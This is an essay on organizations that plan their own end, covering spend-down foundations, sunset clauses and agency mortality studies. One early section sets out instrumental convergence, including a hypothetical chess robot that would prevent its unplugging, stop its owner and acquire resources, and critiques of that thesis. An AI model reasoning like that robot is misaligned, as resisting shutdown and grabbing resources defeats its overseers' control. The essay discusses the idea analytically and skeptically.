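# Organizations That End Themselves: Sunset Laws, Spend-Down Foundations and Planned Dissolution

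## What it means for an organization to end itself

The American businessman Chuck Feeney set up The Atlantic Philanthropies, a charitable foundation, in 1982 and later endowed it with his family's whole stake in the companies he had started. In 2002 its trustees decided to operate it for only a fixed term. According to the foundation's *Our Story*, it committed its last grants in late 2016 and stopped operating in 2020, having given away more than $8 billion.

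When an organization ends itself, somebody has planned the ending. Some foundations spend all their money, and some government agencies expire unless lawmakers renew them. Commissions may disband after delivering their findings, campaigns may stop once they have won, and investment funds may return their investors' money.

Organizations are usually expected to keep going. One that has finished its job, or turned out to be no good at it, still pays its staff, gives its managers a position, and serves clients who would object to losing it. All of these people would lose something definite if it closed, while the savings would be spread thinly over taxpayers or donors who may never notice them. DeLeon's *A theory of termination in the policy process* (1977) described ending a public institution as "emotionally so unpalatable and politically so difficult" that scholars had few instances to study.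 Other political scientists of the period thought termination became harder with time. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) cites Anthony Downs, who held in 1967 that a bureau becomes less likely to die as it ages, and Theodore Lowi, who held that an established agency's resources favor its own survival.

### Instrumental convergence, and why organizations come into it

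A similar expectation in writing about artificial intelligence is called instrumental convergence. This is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to share subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, because these help them achieve their final goals. Staying in operation is the most obvious candidate, and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) illustrates it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

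Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrates the idea with a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. Once unplugged, the robot can't win any more games, so if it always picks the action with the most expected wins, it will act to prevent the unplugging, even though nobody gave it a wish to live. If it expects its owner to keep trying, it has a reason to stop the owner permanently. Extra computing power and money would also bring more wins, so it has a reason to acquire them. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and says they operate unless something explicitly contradicts them. Nothing contradicts them in the chess robot, because its goal includes nothing except chess.

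The robot is imaginary, and writers looking for a real precedent often settle on organizations. Benjamin Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, argues that corporations already meet the textbook definition of an intelligent agent, since they have goals, make plans and use resources to carry the plans out. They have no fixed lifespan, which makes them "potentially immortal", and they compete under something like natural selection, which in his view leads to a survival drive. He even counts shareholders as a danger. If enough of them cash out, the company may not continue, so one of its survival goals is to persuade them to leave their money where it is. (An investment fund that returns its capital on schedule does exactly what this account would lead one to think it avoids.)

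The inventor W. Daniel Hillis (2015), in *I Think, Therefore AI*, observed that people designed governments, corporations and NGOs to serve the common good, and that these bodies then developed goals of their own. Hillis (2019), in *Emergences*, suggested that anyone worried about controlling future AI should first work out how to control corporations, which "ought to be an easier job". In the same discussion, the political scientist Robert Axelrod said that even a small restaurant has two goals, to make money for its owners and to survive. Runciman, in *The Handover*, likewise treats states and corporations as robots that humans began building a few hundred years ago and that need never die.

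The comparison can also serve as an objection. In AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, one reply to one of the arguments is that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, so anyone making the argument has to explain why corporations have not wiped out humanity. In the 2019 discussion, the psychologist Alison Gopnik pointed out to Hillis that people on average became healthier and safer as these large artificial agents arose.

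The precedent is loose because its examples survive for different reasons. The chess robot has a reason to survive because survival serves its goal. Benjamin Kuipers's corporations survive because the ones that didn't are no longer there to observe. The staff who keep a charity going after its work is done are looking after themselves, since the charity's survival no longer serves the founding goal. Strictly speaking, then, an agency that outlives its purpose is a case of people inside an organization having interests that differ from its purpose, not a case of instrumental convergence.

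The thesis of instrumental convergence is also disputed as a claim about AI. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in its best-known statement, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The first is that certain things, such as survival or power, would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals. The second, which Bostrom presents as an implication of the first, is that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those things. Thorstad argues that the second doesn't follow, because agents care about more than one thing at a time. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Neither claim settles how far an agent would go, and he concludes that the leading defenses of instrumental convergence don't establish a version strong enough to support the argument that AI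 systems will seek power to the point of catastrophe. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests the thesis with decision theory and finds partial support for it. Even if an agent's desires are random, rationality makes certain kinds of choices more likely, but not certain, including choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve its present desires.

Thorstad's distinction applies quite well to organizations. Survival might help nearly any foundation do more of its work, yet its trustees might still not pursue it. Atlantic is an odder case because Feeney also disputed the claim that survival would help. He believed that money does more good when donors give it soon, while they are alive, than when they hold it back. If he was right, a perpetual foundation was a worse tool for his purpose, and closing was a way to achieve that purpose rather than give it up.

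### Four ways to come to an end

Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll reviewed twelve studies of central government organizations and found that, on average, more than half of the organizations ceased to exist during the years studied. This is evidence against Downs and Lowi, but it reveals little about self-preservation, since an organization can try to survive and fail. We also need to know how the organizations ended, and people tend to confuse four different cases.

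1. **The organization chooses to end.** The people who govern it could carry on and decide not to, as Atlantic's trustees did.
2. **Others designed it to end.** A legislature writes an expiry date into the statute that creates a commission, and the commissioners who arrive later find the date already there. Kuipers and colleagues report, without much surprise, that bodies with such a clause are less likely to survive.
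3. **Opponents kill it.** A government can abolish a public body or cut off its funds for ideological or electoral reasons, and incoming governments do tend to go after what their predecessors built.
4. **It fails.** Companies run out of money or a rival swallows them. The Australian Wheat Board started as a collective marketing body for farmers and turned into an international grain trader that would sell wheat at almost any moral price, until the scandal over the UN's oil-for-food program in Iraq finished it.

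Only the first two are counterexamples to the idea that organizations preserve themselves. A bankrupt company, or an agency abolished by a hostile minister, may have tried to survive until the end.

Chosen and designed endings differ in who made the choice. When trustees who could have continued vote to close, their decision reveals something about their motives. When an agency expires on a date that lawmakers set, its staff may have badly wanted to go on, so its closure shows that a constraint held in spite of them. Designed endings are therefore more interesting to anyone who doubts that good motives last.

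It is not always clear whether an organization ended itself or was ended by others. To say that Atlantic chose to close means that Feeney and the board chose to close it. Over the years the foundation had more than 300 staff in seven countries, and for them the decision came from above. Proscio writes in *Feeling the Pressures of a Limited Life* that most employees had always known about the closure, but that until about 2011 the knowledge was largely theoretical. An organization that fights one disease can also be hard to classify. If the disease disappears, the board may close the organization because it has succeeded, or donors may lose interest and leave it without money, and the two would look much the same from outside.

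### The legal body and the work it did

Dissolution is the formal end of an organization as a legal or administrative body, whether or not its functions continue. Atlantic Philanthropies dissolved when Chuck Feeney signed the papers at his San Francisco office, with his wife Helga and the foundation's president as witnesses. The Irish Times' *Chuck Feeney dissolves Atlantic Philanthropies after giving away $8bn* included a photograph.

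The definition leaves out functions because researchers disagree about whether an agency has ended if the same people continue its work under another name. Kuipers and colleagues give the example of Dutch air traffic control, which changed its name in 1998 but kept its function. Scholars who study how politicians control the state tend to count even this kind of change as a termination, because it was a political act that altered the organization. Scholars who study institutions over the long run count only bodies that cease to exist in any form. Others fall between these positions. One study treats both partners in a merger as dead and the merged body as newborn, while another counts an agency as dead only if its name, its function and its distance from the president have all changed. Results therefore can't be directly compared across studies, and Kuipers and colleagues prefer to speak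 of "transitions" instead of life and death.

When asking whether an organization has preserved itself, it helps to distinguish the organization from its work. If a dissolved organization's staff, money and duties all pass to a successor entity, the body that takes over from it, little has ended except its registered name.

The wind-down is the period between the decision to close and the closure, when somebody has to deal with the debts, duties, staff and records. Atlantic Philanthropies' wind-down formally lasted eighteen years, but for most of the first decade the foundation operated much like any other, and employees first saw a severance plan in 2012.

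A sunset clause makes a law, program or body expire on a set date unless someone renews it. For example, a statute might create an advisory board that ends after six years unless the legislature votes to keep it. Without the clause, the board would continue if the legislature did nothing.

A spend-down foundation, or limited-life foundation, plans to give away its whole endowment and close. An ordinary foundation keeps its endowment indefinitely and makes grants from the earnings. Atlantic Philanthropies' *Operating for Limited Life* calls Atlantic the largest foundation ever to commit its entire endowment within a fixed period and leave the field voluntarily. A summary in Atlantic's *Limited Life Philanthropy* notes that a growing share of foundations have set an endpoint since the 1990s.

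### Three questions to put to every case

1. Who set the end?
2. Who could have extended it?
3. What remained afterwards?

In *The Atlantic Philanthropies Signs Off*, his farewell letter as the foundation's last president, Oechsli writes that Feeney and the foundation's leadership together decided in 2002 to close it.

The second question concerns the power to extend, meaning the power to postpone or cancel a planned ending. A closing date means little if the people who would gain from delay can move it whenever they like. At Atlantic this power presumably lay with the board that had set the date, at least at first. It shrank because, as Proscio describes, more of the foundation's decisions became impossible to reverse each year. Once the programs have closed and the money has gone to grantees, a board can still change its mind, but it has very little left to extend.

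Atlantic's last big commitment, of more than $740 million, went to the Atlantic Fellows, a program for people working toward fairer and healthier societies. The foundation also left an archive at Cornell University and a website that was to stay up until at least 2025. Oechsli presents the fellowships as a way to advance the foundation's aspirations beyond its own existence. Atlantic therefore gave up its existence but took considerable trouble to preserve its goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* lists the preservation of final goals as a convergent subgoal separate from self-preservation, and Omohundro expects rational systems to create proxies that will promote their ends.

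### Which closures people write about

Most information about how Atlantic closed comes from the foundation itself. Its guide to limited life draws on its own documents and on interviews with its leaders and its current and former staff. Atlantic also commissioned Proscio's account, the third in a series. This is a reason to be careful with judgments about how well the closure went, but not to doubt the dates or the signature, and a newspaper also covered the signing.

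It also suggests why the wider record is lopsided. A foundation that closes on schedule has the money, staff and motive to leave a full account of itself, while one whose trustees quietly drop the closing date has no such reason to publish what it learned. Well-documented closures therefore over-represent successes, and no number of them can show how often organizations that plan to end actually do. Case histories can show that a certain kind of ending is possible and how people brought it about.

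Studies that start with a whole population of agencies and follow both those that end and those that survive avoid this bias, but the dispute over what counts as an ending still applies to them. They also cover only some kinds of organization. Kuipers and colleagues excluded foundations and other nonprofits from their review.

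## Three routes to an ending and how each can be reversed

A planned ending is a promise that people who had no part in making it must often keep. When the date comes, those with the power to extend the organization's life may see good reasons to do so.

The ending holds if the people with the power to extend the organization would gain too little by carrying on to justify what reversing the plan would require of them. They might gain salaries, influence or just the satisfaction of continuing useful work. To reverse the plan, they might have to raise money, win votes or break a public promise. Benefits to anyone else don't count here, so a valuable agency can lapse because no legislator gains much from saving it. If a minister can renew an agency with a signature, even a useless one can survive.

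Planners have three main ways to make an organization more likely to close, and they often combine them. They can use up its resources, so that continuing means finding new ones. They can write an expiry date into a law or contract, so that continuing requires somebody to act. Or they can choose members who want to close and persuade others to agree, which reduces what members would gain from continuing.

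### Running out of money

Once a spend-down foundation has made its last grant, it has no money left to pay its staff, even if they want to continue. In practice, it can then continue only if new donors fund it, and they usually have other uses for their money.

New money can reverse this route, since investments may do better than expected or a rich supporter may step in. Exhaustion is easiest to reverse where the money comes in installments, because someone only has to pay the next one. The US Constitution, for example, forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007), a study of American laws with expiry dates, recounts Alexander Hamilton's argument that this rule would make legislators consider every two years whether to keep an army at all, and vote on it in front of their constituents. Congress has kept the army going by renewing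 its funding each time.

### Making expiry the default

Gersen points out that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. Legislators can repeal a permanent law and extend a temporary one. But blocking a bill is almost always easier than passing one, so it matters a lot which side needs the bill. An agency's opponents have to get a repeal through every stage if its statute is permanent, but a sunset clause shifts that burden to its supporters, who have to get a renewal through.

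Suppose renewal must pass three independent decision points, such as a committee and two chambers, and has a 0.9 chance at each. It passes all three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the body has a 27 percent chance of lapsing. If the chance of passing each point rises to 0.99, the chance of lapsing falls to about 3 percent.

| Illustrative case | Chance of lapse at one renewal | Chance of surviving three renewals in a row |
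|---|---|---|
| One decision-maker, 0.9 | 10% | 73% |
| Three independent decision points, 0.9 each | 27% | 39% |
| Three independent decision points, 0.99 each | 3% | 91% |
| Three at 0.9 each, with a second attempt allowed | 7% | 80% |

These figures are illustrations, not measurements of any real legislature.

Attaching an agency's renewal to a bill that everyone regards as essential can move a sunset from the 27 percent case to the 3 percent case. If the agency's supporters put its renewal in the annual budget, for example, a committee member who dislikes the agency can't vote against it without voting against the budget. The agency doesn't need to win any new support.

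The arithmetic resembles an argument that the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made in their 1973 book *Implementation*, about a federal program in Oakland. *The EDA in Oakland* recounts that they blamed the program's troubles on the number of people whose approval it needed. Their reasoning about starting a program applies equally well to keeping one alive. Both uses are weakened by the fact that real decision points are rarely independent. If the same party runs the committee and both chambers, approval at one stage makes approval at the next more likely. In the extreme case, three decisions that each have a 90 percent chance of approval amount to a single decision, with a 10 percent chance of lapse. Supporters can also try again after a failed vote.

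Some expiry dates can be extended by one official. *The political turmoil* (Kotler Hadari, 2020), a report on temporary laws in Israel, describes a provision that let security guards take their work firearms home. The public security minister could extend it alone, and successive ministers did so for five years. A supreme court justice asked the state's lawyer, "How long does a temporary provision remain temporary?" Requiring a parliamentary vote doesn't always stop extensions either. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, had renewed the 1948 state of emergency every year up to the time of the report.

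Private organizations can also write legal triggers into a charter, trust deed or partnership agreement. The parties may amend these terms, as investors in a fund often do to give it more time, or a court may vary them.

### Why a legislature can't settle the matter in advance

A clause forbidding renewal would do little to ensure that an agency ends, because the next legislature would have the same lawmaking authority and could repeal both the clause and the expiry date by an ordinary vote. Some legal scholars, including Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, disagree and argue that the US Constitution permits a legislature to entrench its laws. The two-year limit on army funding binds Congress because it is in the Constitution, but it limits only the length of each grant, so Congress can renew the funding any number of times.

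In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 6, 1789, Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living and that it is wrong for one generation to try to bind the next. To calculate how long a generation lasts, he used a French mortality table and imagined a society with 23,994 births a year. Half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. After that, most of the people who could have agreed to a law would be gone, and enforcing it would be "an act of force, and not of right." He applied this limit to public debts, constitutions and every ordinary law.

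Jefferson anticipated the decision-point argument by two centuries. He expected the reply that people can always repeal a law they dislike, and answered that representation is unequal, factions capture assemblies, bribery corrupts them, and every proposal runs into obstacles. In practice, he thought, people would find an expiring law "much more manageable" than one they had to repeal.

In his February 1790 reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison agreed that these obstacles make the power to repeal a law weaker than the chance to reject it. But he saw that the same obstacles would also hinder the renewal of good laws. If legislators failed to renew property laws in time, most property rights would disappear, and people who wanted the old rules back would fight those who wanted new ones. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached. He preferred to infer that people consent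 to a law when they don't object to it.

Madison's argument is the stronger one for whole legal systems, and it also applies to single agencies. If legislators support a useful agency and a useless one equally, both face the same 27 percent chance of lapsing. That risk also gives supporters of the useful agency a strong reason to attach its renewal to an essential bill.

### What expiry does to power and information

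Gersen argues that legislators choose temporary laws partly for the power they provide. An expiry date forces a subject onto the agenda of a later legislature. He cites a figure that in 1992, about 56 percent of committee chairs in Congress faced significant constraints on their agendas because of expiring statutes. But the majority that passes a temporary law also gives its successors an easy opportunity to rewrite it. Congress as a whole gains power over the agencies that carry out its laws, since agencies that need renewal must ask Congress for it.

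When a temporary law comes up for renewal, legislators know more than they did when it was passed, and any panic that produced it has had time to subside. Gersen therefore favored temporary laws for new and poorly understood risks, with terrorism after September 2001 as his main example. He conceded that legislators may ignore what they have learned. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on hiring, but it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. Without a systematic study, he could conclude only that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination was the norm.

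Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation, and Experimentalist Governance*, summarized his study of the Knesset, which appeared in full in 2018. Most of the temporary laws he studied had expired, contrary to the common belief that sunset laws rarely do. Temporary laws had also grown from 3.49 percent of all laws in the first Knesset to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth. He found a large gap between practice and the theory that legislators use such laws to experiment and learn. The expiry result is the best evidence here that legal triggers can work, though it concerns laws rather than organizations, and many laws have no staff of their own to fight for an extension.

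Legislators also add expiry dates to help bills pass. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019), in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, found that Israeli government bills with sunset clauses passed significantly more often than government bills in general, and that the government used the clauses to get around opposition. For the US Congress, Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, estimated that a sunset clause raises a bill's chance of becoming law by sixty percent on average, and by about twenty percent for the bills that actually had one. Since sponsors may add sunsets to bills that are already in trouble, they needed a factor that influenced the choice of a sunset but did not otherwise affect the bill's prospects, and they used the number of children the legislator had. This is an unusual basis for an estimate, and the direction of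 the effect is easier to believe than its size.

Some programs exist only because their sponsors promised they would end. Once they exist, people seem to judge them more kindly. In *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020) asked 1,206 Israelis about a policy allowing physical force in the interrogation of terrorism suspects. When they presented the policy as new, 59.2 percent of respondents approved it. When they presented it as already in force, 74.8 percent would extend it, with no significant difference between six months and five years in force. They gave respondents no information about whether the policy worked.

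These were members of the public, not legislators, and the experiment covered a single policy in one country. Still, it points to a real difficulty with legal triggers. A sunset clause changes the legal default to expiry, but the people who decide on renewal may go on treating the existing arrangement as normal. Motsenok and colleagues suggest requiring a larger majority for an extension than for the original approval, which would raise the cost of reversal directly. (If the requirement were in an ordinary statute, a later majority could presumably repeal that too.)

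*The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes tying the trigger to evidence instead of a date. An independent reviewer, probably the agency's own inspector general, would periodically compare a major regulation's costs and benefits. If the regulation turned out to do net harm, the agency would have to rescind it, modify it or justify it afresh. This addresses Madison's worry about good laws lapsing by accident. But because the agency that wrote the rule could justify it afresh, it would keep much of the power to extend it.

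### Lobbying at each renewal

Critics of expiry dates object that each one leads to another round of lobbying, because it gives a program's beneficiaries a fixed occasion to press for renewal and legislators a chance to collect favors in return.

Gersen replies that a temporary law is worth less to those who lobby for it. Suppose a subsidy brings an industry a benefit *v* each year, and the industry discounts benefits by a factor δ for each year it must wait. A permanent subsidy is then worth *v*/(1 − δ). With a benefit of $1 million a year and δ = 0.9, a permanent subsidy is worth $10 million and a three-year subsidy is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = $2.71 million. If the industry spent $2.71 million to win the first three years and the same on every renewal forever, its spending would have a present value of $10 million, the most it would have spent on a permanent subsidy, so lobbying in installments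 need not cost more than lobbying once. Lobbyists must also defend permanent laws against repeal, and a lobbyist who must return in three years has more reason to tell legislators the truth.

The sum leaves out the cost of organizing each campaign. Gersen also admits that total lobbying might rise, because temporary laws cost less to obtain and may attract smaller groups that could never have afforded a permanent one. He calls such calculations "highly speculative."

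His reply is fairly convincing on whether expiry wastes money but much less so on whether programs end. An industry that will lose $2.71 million has a strong motive to turn up at every renewal, and the taxpayers who would save the money mostly don't. *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen, 2021) follows a large public subsidy that began as a local fix for a temporary problem and grew in scope and size through repeated extension, until repeal became exceedingly difficult. Each extension can increase the number of people who would lose out if the next one were refused.

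### Wanting to close

Internalized commitment removes the gain from continuing, so people who have it don't need a statute to make them stop. Chuck Feeney, for example, preferred to give early and had nothing to gain from a perpetual foundation.

Turnover undoes commitment, sometimes quickly. Jefferson's 19 years was in effect an estimate of how long it takes for most of the people who made a decision to be gone. A board turns over much faster. If three of its nine members leave each year, people who never voted for the closing date will be a majority within two years. They may have joined because they liked the organization's work, and may be reluctant to close it.

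The original members can also have second thoughts. A program may start to succeed in its final year, or a grantee may have no other source of money. These can be good reasons to stay open, and a sincere trustee may find them harder to resist than a cynical one would.

It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether trustees are committed to closing, since trustees who only say they will close can behave for years like those who mean it. But outsiders can check whether the trustees are making the decision hard to reverse while they still support it, for instance by signing binding grants that use up the endowment.

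## How often organizations end, and how often by choice

To judge how unusual it is for an organization to end itself, we need to know how often organizations end for any reason. Herbert Kaufman, one of the first political scientists to count, found in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) that American federal agencies seldom ended. Lewis found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that most of the agencies he studied did. Both findings can be right because the two men studied different agencies.

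### Kaufman's survivors

Kaufman compared the agencies inside the federal executive departments in 1923 and 1973. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) reports that 15 percent of the 1923 agencies had disappeared by 1973, an average of about a third of one percent a year.

Lewis and Glor give different figures for the same study. Lewis writes that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended, which would be 6 percent. *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?* (Glor 2013), which collects mortality figures from 33 studies, gives 27 percent of 421, apparently because the number of deaths was mistaken for a percentage at some point. If 27 deaths made up 15 percent, Kaufman must have started with about 180 agencies in 1923. The figure of 421 would then cover every agency on either the 1923 or the 1973 list, including about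 240 younger ones that were listed because they existed in 1973. None of those could have counted as a death, so they don't belong in a death rate.

Even the 15 percent is too low as a guide to agencies in general. Kaufman said that his selection leaned "heavily in favor of continuity." His starting group included only agencies that existed in 1923, so the weakest had already gone, and many of the rest carried out core functions of the state. He measured how long established agencies last and missed most of those that ended young. An agency that Congress created in 1933 and abolished in 1943, for example, would appear on neither list.

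### Lewis's newcomers

Lewis avoided this problem by tracking each agency from its creation. He used the *United States Government Manual*, the federal government's official handbook, which has an appendix of abolished agencies, and found 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. Lewis gives this as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, which is the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the article.

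A percentage of this kind depends on how long the researcher tracks the organizations. A better measure is the hazard rate, the chance that an organization ends in a given year if it has survived until then. Lewis's data contain 6,550 agency-years. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and abolished it in 1995, so that agency accounts for 23 of them. Dividing the 251 deaths by the total gives a hazard rate of about 3.8 percent a year, more than ten times the rate implied by Kaufman's figures. If the rate stayed constant, half of all new agencies would be gone after about 18 years.

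Glor gets only 1.2 percent a year from the same study by dividing the overall percentage of agencies that ended by the 51 years it covered. This treats an agency created in 1990 as if it had been at risk since 1946. The method also caps the annual rate at 100 percent divided by the number of years covered. Glor includes a study of Finnish newspapers that covers 192 years, so its rate could not exceed 0.52 percent a year even if every newspaper had folded within a week. Glor's surprising conclusion that government organizations end faster than businesses rests on rates like these, and I would not rely on it.

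Lewis's own figure also needs care because it combines two kinds of termination. In the first, the government eliminated an agency along with all its functions. In the second, an agency's name, location and function all changed, so that it lost its identity while its staff and some of its work carried on. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, they targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department. The Bureau of Mines disappeared along with its staff and most of its functions. The National Biological Service also counts as terminated, but most of its staff and functions moved to the third agency, the United States Geological Survey, which survived.

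Lewis also left out advisory commissions, many of which presumably disband after finishing a report. His study therefore provides little evidence about one of the most familiar kinds of planned ending.

### Who ends government agencies

Political turnover was one of the main reasons agencies ended in Lewis's data. An agency's hazard rate was about 67 percent higher when the president came from a different party than the president who was in office when the agency was created. It was also about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the White House as when the parties divided them. The risk was greatest when an agency created while one party held both later faced a government in which the other party held both. Lewis estimated that this more than tripled the hazard rate.

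The Bureau of Agricultural Economics is a typical example of an agency that others shut down. Its cotton price forecasts had annoyed members of Congress, and its community survey in Mississippi had angered Southern conservatives. When the Eisenhower administration took office, its agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, abolished the bureau without needing its staff's consent and gave its functions to two other agencies.

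The agencies of the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's program against the Depression, are an exception. Boin and colleagues followed 63 federal bodies that appeared between 1933 and 1936. By 2007 only 16 still existed, and about half had not lasted more than 12 years. A president and Congress from Roosevelt's own Democratic Party abolished 83 percent of those that ended, while the Reagan administration, which had promised to cut bureaucracy, abolished none. Eight of the 63 were relief organizations, which lasted 8 years on average, compared with 31 for the rest. Some of the relief organizations probably closed because the emergency had passed, which is closer to a planned ending than what happened to the Bureau of Mines.

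Lewis's estimates imply that agencies designed to be temporary, such as the Resolution Trust Corporation, had a hazard rate nearly four times that of comparable permanent agencies, so they tended to have shorter lives. The estimates don't show how many of them closed on time, which would be more useful to know.

Counts from other populations vary widely, and the table gives six of them. One comes from *Explaining the survival of public organizations* (van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues, 2018), which studied American agencies outside the cabinet departments and found that crowding affected their chances of survival, as it does for competing restaurants.

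| Population | Ended | What counted as an ending |
|---|---|---|
| New US federal agencies, 1946–1997 (Lewis) | 251 of 426 (59%) | Elimination, or a new name, location and function together |
| New Deal bodies, followed to 2007 (Boin and colleagues) | 47 of 63 (75%) | Abolition, merger or split |
| US independent agencies, 1935–2011 (van Witteloostuijn and colleagues) | 74 of 142 (52%) | Termination, including of some agencies founded before 1933 |
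| Irish state agencies, 1922–2009 (Glor) | 228 of 336 (68%) | Disbanding, merger, split, replacement or transfer |
| Canadian federal departments, 1867–2010 (Glor) | 85 of 117 (73%) | End of the department as a legal entity |
| West German federal agencies, 1949–2006 (Glor) | 22 of 140 (16%) | Disappearance from a register, a new name and location together, or privatization |

The periods differ too much to rank the countries by these percentages, and the definition of an ending matters just as much. Kuipers and colleagues mention a sample in which 109 of 153 agencies, or 71 percent, ended within 23 years. The researchers counted an agency as ended when its governance structure ended, meaning the roles of its managers and how they answered for their work. Kuipers and colleagues suspect that this definition produced many of the recorded endings.

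### The dangerous fifth year

If Downs was right that agencies grow safer with age, they should be most likely to end right after they are created. One could equally argue that they grow more vulnerable with age, as the politicians who created and protected them leave office.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed something between the two. When politicians create an agency, they don't know whether it will do what they want or be competent. They find out slowly, because agencies seldom make the news, and when they do the news is usually bad. Abolishing an agency is expensive and practically impossible to undo, so politicians do better to wait for more evidence. Few agencies should therefore be abolished in their first year or two. The risk should rise as evidence of failure comes in, and then fall, presumably because an agency that has gone many years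 without a disaster is probably decent.

Lewis's data on postwar agencies fit this pattern, with the hazard rate over an agency's first fifty years peaking at five years. Downs was right that old agencies are relatively safe, but wrong about new ones. Learning by politicians could explain the pattern, but Carpenter and Lewis point out that the risk might also rise because an agency's founding supporters lose office, and fall later because the agency has found new supporters.

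They also predicted, and found, that agencies are less likely to die when the government's deficit is high. Closing an agency costs money at first, although politicians nearly always justify it as a way to save money. The government has to pay severance and relocation, perhaps buy off the agency's clients, and arrange for someone else to do any work that continues. In 1996, when Republicans wanted to abolish the Department of Energy, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that most of its programs would go on anyway. She cited a study of an earlier proposal that put the savings at $3.5 million, all from eliminating her own office and staff. O'Leary had an interest in keeping the department, but the deficit finding gives her argument some support.

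### Companies

Companies end at a higher rate than agencies. In *The mortality of companies*, West, Bettencourt and Daepp examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009 and found a typical half-life of about ten years, whatever the business. That corresponds to a hazard rate of about 6.7 percent a year, compared with 3.8 percent for Lewis's agencies.

They also found that the hazard rate stayed roughly constant over long periods. A company that had traded for forty years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one that had traded for four. This is quite unlike the pattern for agencies, and it counts against the idea that organizations get better at surviving with practice.

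But "death" here includes mergers, acquisitions and splits as well as liquidations, in which a company sells its assets and closes. Mergers and acquisitions are much more common causes than liquidations. After a merger, the factories may run as before under a different name on the stock exchange, and the owners may have voted for it because they liked the price. Liquidation looks more like a real ending, but it includes both companies that couldn't pay their debts and any that could have continued and chose to close. The half-life doesn't measure how many closed by choice.

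Listed companies also had to do well enough to get listed. Glor reports a study of about 155,000 newly founded businesses in Munich and Upper Bavaria, many of them one-person firms, in which 65 percent had disappeared within about nine years. The researchers counted a business as dead when it came off the official register, so the figure would not distinguish owners who went bankrupt from those who chose to stop.

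### Associations, unions and charities

Studies of nonprofit organizations are more helpful, because some of them count disbanding separately from merger. Glor's collection includes one such study, of American trade associations, by Aldrich, Staber, Zimmer and Beggs (1990). Of 3,339 associations with known founding dates, 2,248 were still active in 1983. Another 355 had disbanded, 460 had merged or let a bigger association absorb them, 77 had turned into something else, and 199 had dropped out of the historical record.

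Two reasonable definitions of organizational death give different figures. Aldrich and colleagues counted only disbandings and got 10.6 percent, while Glor also counted the other endings and got about a third.

Glor's appendices allow the same comparison for several other populations.

| Population | All endings | Ended outright | Share of endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trade associations, 1900–1983 | 1,091 | 355 | 33% |
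| US labor unions, 1836–1985 | 461 | 191 | 41% |
| US federal executive bodies, 1933–1982 | 1,414 | 314 | 22% |
| Norwegian ministries, 1947–2010 | 24 | 1 | 4% |

Among the unions, the federal bodies and the ministries, most endings were really transfers or combinations of some kind. Among the trade associations just under half were. The Norwegian ministries are the extreme case. Of 24 endings, 15 were complex reorganizations, 8 were mergers, absorptions or splits, and exactly one was a plain disbanding. (It would be nice to know which ministry that was.)

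Small charities seem to behave differently. Of 389 voluntary social service organizations studied in Toronto, 107 died between 1970 and 1982, only five of them through mergers, perhaps because small organizations with little money and few members have nothing that another organization would want to take over. The death rate peaked at age five, the same age Carpenter and Lewis found for federal agencies, though that may be a coincidence.

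None of this shows how many organizations wanted to stop, because a group that achieved its goal and a group whose members stopped paying dues are both recorded as disbanded. A study of Irish newspapers between 1800 and 1975 is unusual in mentioning success at all. Of 1,017 newspapers, 897 disappeared. Glor's appendix records the study's definition of death as disappearance due to failure "or (infrequently) success," along with mergers and absorptions, but doesn't give the number that ended through success.

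### Foundations that expect to close

Unlike the other studies, research on foundations has asked whether they intend to close, but the answers don't show how many go on to close.

For *Perpetuity or Limited Lifespan* (2009), Renz and Wolcheck surveyed more than 5,800 American family foundations in 2008 and got usable answers from 1,074, or a little over 18 percent. Of these, 12 percent planned to limit their lifespan, 25 percent were undecided, and the rest expected to continue forever.

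A foundation whose founder was alive was three times as likely to expect to spend down as one whose founder had died. That fits the idea that commitment to closing weakens as the people who made it leave, but it could also be because foundations that plan to close may do so before or soon after the founder dies, and so drop out of later surveys. Renz and Wolcheck acknowledge that their survey necessarily missed every foundation that had already spent its money. As with Kaufman's problem, a list of living organizations under-represents those with short lives, and here the missing ones are the foundations that closed as planned.

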